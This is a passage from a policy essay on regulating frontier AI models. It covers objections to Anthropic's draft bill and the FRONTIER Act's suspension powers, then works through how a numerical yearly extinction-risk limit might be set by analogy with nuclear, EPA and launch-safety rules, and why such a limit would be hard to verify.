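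Critics of Anthropic's draft object mainly to the burden it places on the government. The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the least demanding audits.

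Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to existing ones for urgent chemical and workplace dangers, and said the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which the draft takes from California law.

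Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and debate it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would work roughly this way. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could then demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

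This seems a better answer to Cimino's concern than a trial beforehand. If the government wrongly blocks a model, the company loses several weeks of business, which may be very expensive but is recoverable. The harm from a model that a court wrongly refuses to block may be permanent. The argument is weaker the longer an order lasts, though, and the Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days by making a fresh finding.

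### One in 10,000 a year

A legislature might borrow a number from nuclear power regulation. American regulators require the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000, according to Behrens and Özcan. Most such accidents would kill few people or none. The same limit would allow far more expected deaths if it were applied to an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people.

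If everyone dies in the catastrophe, each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. Over 70 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^70 ≈ 0.007

This is 7 in 1,000, or 70 times the EPA's presumptive limit for a factory's most exposed neighbour. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 a year

The calculation also works in reverse. To hold each person's lifetime risk to 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance must be about 0.0001/70, or 1 in 700,000. The table gives the results for the benchmarks used for air pollution:

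| Limit | Yearly chance that everyone dies | Lifetime risk per person | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 1,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11,400 |
| 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million | 1 in a million | 114 |
| One expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 114 million | 1 |

The EPA could tolerate a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 for a factory's neighbours because few people face a risk that high. A catastrophe that kills everyone puts the whole world at the same risk, so the same limit would allow up to 11,400 expected deaths a year. A limit of one expected death a year would be 11,400 times stricter.

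The number of companies also matters. If ten developers each created an independent 1 in 700,000 risk, the total would be about 1 in 70,000. American launch regulators faced a similar problem with rockets. They limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, then in 2016 replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

Copying other industries does not give a single number either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

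The FRONTIER Act's test would compare the deaths expected from a model with its benefits. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of killing everybody amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, roughly the value implied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's price for radiation exposure, those deaths would cost $8 trillion a year, or about a fifteenth of the world's economic output. A model that carried this risk would therefore pass the test if it raised output by 10 percent.

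### When everyone dies together

A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year means an expected 800,000 deaths a year. That is comparable to the toll of a major disease, but a disease leaves survivors who can study it, treat it and tighten the rules. With the extinction risk, most likely nobody dies in a given year, and if the catastrophe happens, no one is left to correct the mistake or compensate the victims.

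A count of expected deaths also leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, with each person living 70 years. About 1.1 trillion people would live in that time. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 114 million lives, compared with 800,000 if only people alive today are counted.

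Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born. Koessler and colleagues treat the value of future generations as one of the moral choices that anyone setting a risk threshold has to make. But even someone who gives unborn people no weight may think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths, since most people want their children, their country or their work to outlast them.

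A lifetime is also an odd period for measuring a risk to the species. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would add up to almost 10 percent over 1,000 years, while a yearly risk of 1 in 700,000 would add up to about 0.14 percent.

Some regulators already treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, and a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills a hundred. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted chance a hundredfold. Extending the rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 6 × 10^22 per year, which is far too small to use. The Dutch rule was never meant for extinction, but extending it shows that a strong aversion to large accidents amounts to a ban if the possible death toll is high enough.

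### Can anyone check the number?

The main objection to a legal number is that nobody could verify compliance. Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a yearly risk is below 1 in 700,000 would require the world to survive for about 2.1 million years. Weinberg's reactor engineers could at least imagine running 1,000 reactors at once to gather data faster, but there is only one world to observe, and the first failure would end the observations.

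When a calculated risk is very small, the overall risk may depend mostly on the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose a company's analysis gives a risk of 1 in a billion a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the company's figure and seven times the limit of 1 in 700,000.

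A numerical limit also rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, compiled numerical limits from many industries but did not want regulators to demand "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments" from AI companies. Koessler and colleagues share this concern and suggest using outside assessors, or asking separate experts about each stage of an attack so that no single expert controls the total. This would make cheating harder, but the estimate could still be inaccurate. If an attack has five stages and each expert's estimate is too low by a factor of three, multiplying the estimates gives a total that is too low by a factor of 243.

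The usual reply is that a regulator who permits a model, or a company that releases one, has in effect already decided that the model's chance of causing a catastrophe is low enough. Campos and colleagues argue that developers now make this choice through the safeguards they adopt, and that outsiders can hardly see it. The FDA made the same point about safety factors in 1979.

The reply is right that refusing to name a number does not avoid the choice. But naming one does not necessarily improve the choice, because a company can state a limit of 1 in a million and behave exactly as before. Whether the number helps depends on where the risk estimates fall. If credible experts put a model's yearly risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, they disagree by a factor of a thousand, but all their estimates exceed a limit of 1 in 700,000, so the model fails the test despite the uncertainty. If their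 estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, they fall on both sides of the limit, and the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

A law can also use a number without requiring companies to prove they meet it. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals partly to decide which general requirements reactors need. Congress could similarly set a tolerable risk for AI and have an agency translate it into capability tests that developers must pass and minimum safeguards they must adopt. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach, except that the company would choose the number instead of the government.

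The translation would still leave the agency a lot of discretion. In the biological attack example, officials who wanted to approve a model could keep the limit of 1 in 1,000 but assume that two groups a year would attempt an attack instead of ten. A lower potency estimate for ethylene oxide would loosen the EPA's limits in much the same way. A law that set a number would therefore also need to specify who makes the estimates and give outsiders a way to challenge them.
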